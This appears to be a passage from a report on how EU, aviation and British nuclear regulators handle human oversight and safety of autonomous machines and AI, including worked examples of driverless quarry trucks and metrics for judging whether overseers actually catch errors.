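The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, more than a year before the deadline for the delegated acts. It already contains requirements for machines whose behaviour develops through learning and for autonomous mobile machines.

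A learning machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Where relevant, the machine must also display or signal to operators, in a form they can understand, its planned actions and the reasons for them. For a truck, that might be a light or sound before it turns, which could have helped the water-cart driver in the Western Australian collision described earlier.

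For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation requires a supervisory function where relevant. It works like this:

1. The supervisor remotely receives a full and accurate view of the machine's operation and position.
2. The machine warns the supervisor of dangerous situations that need intervention, including impending ones.
3. The supervisor can remotely stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position and into a safe state. These actions are possible only when the supervisor can see the area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working.
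4. If the supervisory function isn't active, the machine can't operate.

This is much more specific than Article 14, but it doesn't guarantee that the supervisor is paying attention, because the function can be active while the person at the screen is looking at a phone. The regulation also lets a machine in automatic mode restart without human intervention only if this doesn't create a hazardous situation. The two Western Australian trucks that drove off while operators were boarding them would not have met this condition.

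### When a remotely supervised truck complies with both

Suppose a quarry in the EU runs driverless trucks that use AI to detect people. Article 14 won't apply directly to these trucks, but the delegated acts must reflect it, so its wording is the best guide to what manufacturers will need to do. The verdicts in the table are illustrative because no court has yet applied these duties.

| Arrangement | Has the employer avoided or reduced the danger? | Can people oversee the truck effectively? |
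|---|---|---|
| The truck brakes by itself for people. A controller can see its mode and surroundings and stop it. Recovery crews lock it before approaching. | Yes | Yes |
| The truck depends on the controller to brake, and one controller watches 20 trucks. | For the former driver, but not for people on foot | No |
| A safety driver stays in the cab although a remote controller could do the job equally well. | No | Yes, while the driver pays attention |
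| The truck works alone in a fenced area and stops if anyone opens the gate. Nobody supervises it. | Probably | No |

The second arrangement fails under both bodies of law because the controller can't respond in time to protect people on foot.

In the third, where the aims seem to clash, the employer can meet both by moving the driver to a control room, because Article 14 doesn't specify where the overseer must be. The aims actually conflict only if remote supervision isn't good enough yet and people outside the truck still depend on the driver. Workplace law protects everyone involved but has no rule for weighing one person's risk against another's, so the employer may have to postpone the automation or close the road to everyone else.

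In the fourth arrangement, a fence probably protects workers better than a person watching a screen would. Adding a remote supervisor costs money but puts nobody in danger. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the level of autonomy and the context, so someone who answers alarms and can stop the truck may be enough.

Article 14's provisions on stop buttons and overrides could cause harm if a manufacturer applied them mechanically. A stop button that shut down a mine's ventilation would be dangerous, but the article requires a halt "in a safe state", so the button can switch off the AI and leave the fans running on their backup controller. It would also be dangerous to let someone cancel emergency braking half a second before a collision. A manufacturer could argue that the words "as appropriate and proportionate" allow it to give nobody that power, but this argument is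 untested with regulators.

### EASA's rules for aviation

The AI Act's high-risk requirements now reach machinery through sector-specific rules, as they already did for aviation. When the EU makes aviation rules for AI safety components, it has to take those requirements "into account". For machinery, the delegated acts have to ensure that the requirements "are reflected", which seems stricter.

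EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, based on the AI Act's requirements. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, but only systems that learn from data through supervised or unsupervised learning. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes the agency as wanting to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". One respondent to EASA's survey of professionals similarly suggested that aviation should start with roles where failure matters least.

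EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. The proposal would link the general framework to existing aviation regulations, the agency says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. That link matters because general specifications don't set out what a particular airline or air traffic service has to do. An EASA overview from September 2026 lists the agency's recent AI work but doesn't mention a second proposal.

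The follow-up that did appear, on 3 June 2026, is a draft concept paper, which is guidance rather than law. EASA (2026) says the paper extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent during the operation, and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Comments closed on 12 August.

In the September paper to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) groups its requirements under four themes: AI assurance, transparency and explainability, human oversight, and ethics. It calls them "mutually supporting" and advises against treating them as separate checklists, so it doesn't rank control above transparency. At a minimum, introducing AI must not lower safety expectations. Above that minimum, the amount of evidence required depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the system.

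For example, a tool may not need separate approval if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does need approval if an organisation relies on that output without checking it. An airline could therefore reduce its paperwork by promising that staff will check everything, and EASA would need to find out whether those staff have the time and knowledge to do so. EASA's suggested questions for regulators include whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

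Removing people from danger isn't one of the four themes. EASA acknowledges that some AI applications reduce existing risks, but its framework doesn't set a lower standard for systems that keep workers out of hazardous places.

### HSE and the British nuclear regulator

HSE applies existing law to AI and doesn't rank the three aims. Anyone whose use of AI affects workplace safety has to carry out a risk assessment that covers cyber security threats, and control the risks so far as is reasonably practicable. The central principle is that those who create a risk are best placed to manage it. HSE wants industry to eventually manage AI like any other risk, and is helping to develop benchmarks for its safe use.

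HSE's statement of this approach doesn't set separate duties of human oversight or transparency. Both can still be necessary in practice, since an employer can hardly assess the risks of a robot whose limits the supplier won't disclose. The flexibility suits a fast-changing field, because an employer doesn't have to keep a human supervisor where a fence works better. But it also places a heavy burden on small companies without the expertise to judge an AI system, and a benchmark would help them more than another statement of principles.

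Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), commissioned by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), reviews published AI principles and finds nine recurring categories, including functional safety, transparency and human oversight. It notes that the principles can conflict and affect different groups differently. Adelard doesn't rank them, but recommends that the nuclear industry agree on its own set and work out what evidence would support each one. This is consultants' advice, not ONR policy, and Adelard thinks the industry is at an early stage.

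None of the nine categories is about removing people from danger. Adelard mentions approaches that would weigh a project's safety benefit together with the risk of not doing it. These would count the radiation dose that workers avoid in a robot's favour. But Adelard's own method starts with what happens when the AI fails and whether anyone would notice.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
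|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are easy to detect | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |
| Failures are hard or impossible to detect | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |

The second row matters most for oversight. An operator can see a robot drop a pipe and stop it, but has no reason to intervene when a robot records a corroded weld as sound, because the answer is plausible. Adelard concludes that a regulator can't assume operators will step in, because people can't recognise some AI failures. An owner therefore doesn't reduce the risk by listing a human supervisor as protection against such failures.

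Adelard recommends developing and trialling assurance methods for systems with limited control before attempting full autonomy. It also warns that AI may not be feasible in some safety-critical uses. Both are reasons for caution about replacing people, but the decision on a particular robot depends on a risk assessment and, on British nuclear sites, on the safety case.

### Oversight on paper

A company can satisfy the wording of an oversight duty by appointing someone who has no realistic chance of preventing harm. The AI Act makes this easier by splitting the duty between the provider and the deployer. The provider can supply a display and a stop button, and the deployer can assign a trained employee with the authority to press it. Both then appear to comply, even if nobody has worked out whether that employee has enough time to react.

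*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes how companies that need to document who oversees a system point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. The example comes from general business software, but a mine could make the same mistake with a shift roster.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the deeper objection that better systems are harder to supervise, because people trust an accurate system more and are then less likely to notice its failures. The essay argues that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses such limits. This goes a little too far, since Article 14 explicitly mentions overreliance, but it only requires providers to help people stay aware of the tendency. The experiments described earlier suggest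 that awareness alone often doesn't help people catch a specific error.

The clearest answer from a regulator comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. It published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) in September 2025 and a checklist in May 2026. EDPS (2026) calls for organisations to treat oversight as "a safeguard, not a formality" and to measure it, for example by how many errors overseers detect and how often they override the system. It also calls for managers to receive these figures regularly and for more than one person to check high-stakes decisions. The law firm DLA Piper concludes that organisations will have to show how people's involvement works in practice, not just in policy documents.

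The detection rate is more useful than the override rate. Suppose a tank robot's software assesses 10,000 floor plates a year and gets 20 wrong (invented figures). One engineer overrides 15 of the wrong assessments and nothing else. Another overrides 15 correct assessments and misses every error. Both have an override rate of 0.15%, but the first detects 75% of the errors and the second detects none. To calculate the detection rate, the owner has to know about the errors the engineers missed, which requires planted test errors or a second inspection.

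Neither measure covers response speed. A quarry would also have to test whether its controllers respond in time on ordinary shifts with the usual number of trucks.

Technical standards could make such tests routine. *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, offers practical recommendations until a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight is ready. According to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), that standard, EN 18229-1, will provide structured methods for turning the legal duties into engineering and management measures. It would be most useful for dangerous machinery if it required manufacturers to state how many seconds a supervisor has to respond to each foreseeable hazard, so that inspectors could time responses on site against those limits.
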